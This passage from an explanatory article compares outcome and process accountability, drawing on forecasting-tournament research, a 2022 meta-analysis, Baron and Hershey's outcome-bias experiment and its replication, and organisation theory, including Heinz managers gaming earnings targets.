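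Forecasting also suits outcome accountability unusually well, because every question had a clear answer and people got many chances to learn. Chang and colleagues expect process accountability to work better where standard practice reliably produces good results. They add that the more precisely people can define that practice, the easier it is to hand the job to an algorithm. A dissertation from the same research programme, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), found that accountability generally didn't improve judgements on highly random or politically charged tasks, and sometimes worsened them.

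### Too much conformity or too much deviation

When conditions change, people can follow the rules too closely or stray too far from them. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, studied how accountability affects both errors. As Chang and colleagues describe the study, people accountable for following clear guidelines tend to fall back on standard practice, which protects them from blame if things go wrong. People accountable for outcomes experiment more, but may flounder if nobody tells them how to get the results.

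Experimenting is useful only if people can find a better method than the standard one. In a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen, people accountable for accuracy were less likely to use a rule the experimenters gave them. In a flight simulator, by contrast, holding pilots accountable for outcomes made them better at improvising when conditions changed.

A later meta-analysis weakly supports a distinction between simple and complex tasks. Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments and found no significant overall difference in performance between outcome and process accountability. Performance on complex tasks was 0.48 standard deviations better under outcome accountability, while performance on simple tasks was 0.96 standard deviations better under process accountability.

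The results behind these averages varied widely between experiments, even among tasks of similar complexity. The classification was also sensitive to small differences in score. Two tasks involved predicting job applicants' performance, but one counted as complex and the other as simple because their complexity scores differed by one point. The sample sizes in the paper's table add up to 1,362, but the text gives a total of 1,080, and two unrelated experiments have identical sample sizes. All the studies date from 2002 or later, so the analysis leaves out the experiments of Simonson and Staw and of Siegel-Jacobs and Yates.

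### Outcome bias

In the tournament, good and bad luck could partly even out over many forecasts, but luck can't even out when a judge looks at only one decision. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, showed that people rate the same decision as better if it happens to turn out well, even when they know everything the decision-maker knew.

One of their cases involved a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. If the life expectancy of 70 applies to patients who survive the operation, the man could expect 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 more years with the operation and 10 without it, so the decision was at least reasonable.

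Twenty students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They saw the case once with a successful operation and once with a fatal one, and also rated versions in which the patient made the choice. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the test with 692 people, who each saw only one version:

| Study | Who decided | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
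|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Physician | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| 1988 | Patient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 2023 | Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 |
| 2023 | Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 |

The bias was larger in the replication, probably because participants couldn't remember and repeat an earlier rating. It appeared even among people who said the outcome shouldn't affect their judgement. A supervisor who means to judge only the process may therefore find it hard to do so after learning the result.

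Results can still be fair evidence about a decision. If a judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a reason to suspect that the decision was careless. Repeated results can also reveal unknown probabilities, just as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck shows roughly how many are red. Baron and Hershey call the effect of a result on the rating a bias only when the judge already has this information.

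### What organisations monitor

Organisation theorists make a similar distinction between behaviour control, which means supervising what workers do, and output control, which means measuring what they produce. William Ouchi argued in 1979 that managers can supervise workers' actions if they know which actions lead to a good product. If they don't know but can measure the product, they can reward results. If they can do neither, Ouchi expected them to rely on shared values and on choosing the right people.

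In 1985 Kathleen Eisenhardt combined this view with agency theory, a branch of economics that also asks who should bear the risk of bad luck. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, apply a simple version of the theory to intelligence analysts:

output = effort + luck

pay = salary + b × output

Here b is the bonus rate, which is zero under pure process accountability. Suppose an analyst's effort is worth 10 and luck adds or subtracts 6. If b is 0.5, the same effort earns a bonus of 8 in a good year and 2 in a bad one. The theory predicts that workers will prefer a fixed salary when luck matters more. What employers should prefer is less clear, because they don't want to pay for luck, but holding analysts accountable for results also lets employers pass on the blame for mistakes.

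Good measures of results can be hard to find. A correct warning may look wrong afterwards because the government acted on it and prevented the event. Workers can also game the measure. Heinz once paid its division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, so the managers changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services they hadn't yet received. Their divisions reported steady growth, but the practice cost the company money overall.

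Process accountability can fail when people put more effort into looking rigorous than into getting the answer right. *Do the Right Thing*, a simulation with staff from several advertising agencies, found that accountable managers sometimes emphasised the information their colleagues would accept over the most accurate information. However, *How to improve project funding decisions* (van Rinsum, 2020), an eye-tracking study, reports that a focus on process led to better decisions.

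Managers' preferences depend on trust as well as on such evidence. In a study described by Patil and colleagues, managers favoured outcome accountability for people they distrusted. American liberals tended to want it for companies' hiring decisions, while conservatives tended to want it for public-school teachers. When participants learned that a group had cheated to meet its targets, those who trusted the group blamed the targets, while those who distrusted it wanted stricter ones.

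Many organisations judge both process and outcome. Some banks, for example, limit the risks that traders may take but reward them for profits made within those limits. A trader who breaks the limits can lose their job even if the trade makes money. In the forecasting tournament, the hybrid group came close to the outcome group in accuracy and to the process group in persuasiveness. But Patil and colleagues warn that people given two goals often neglect one of them, so a combined system can perform worse than either alone.
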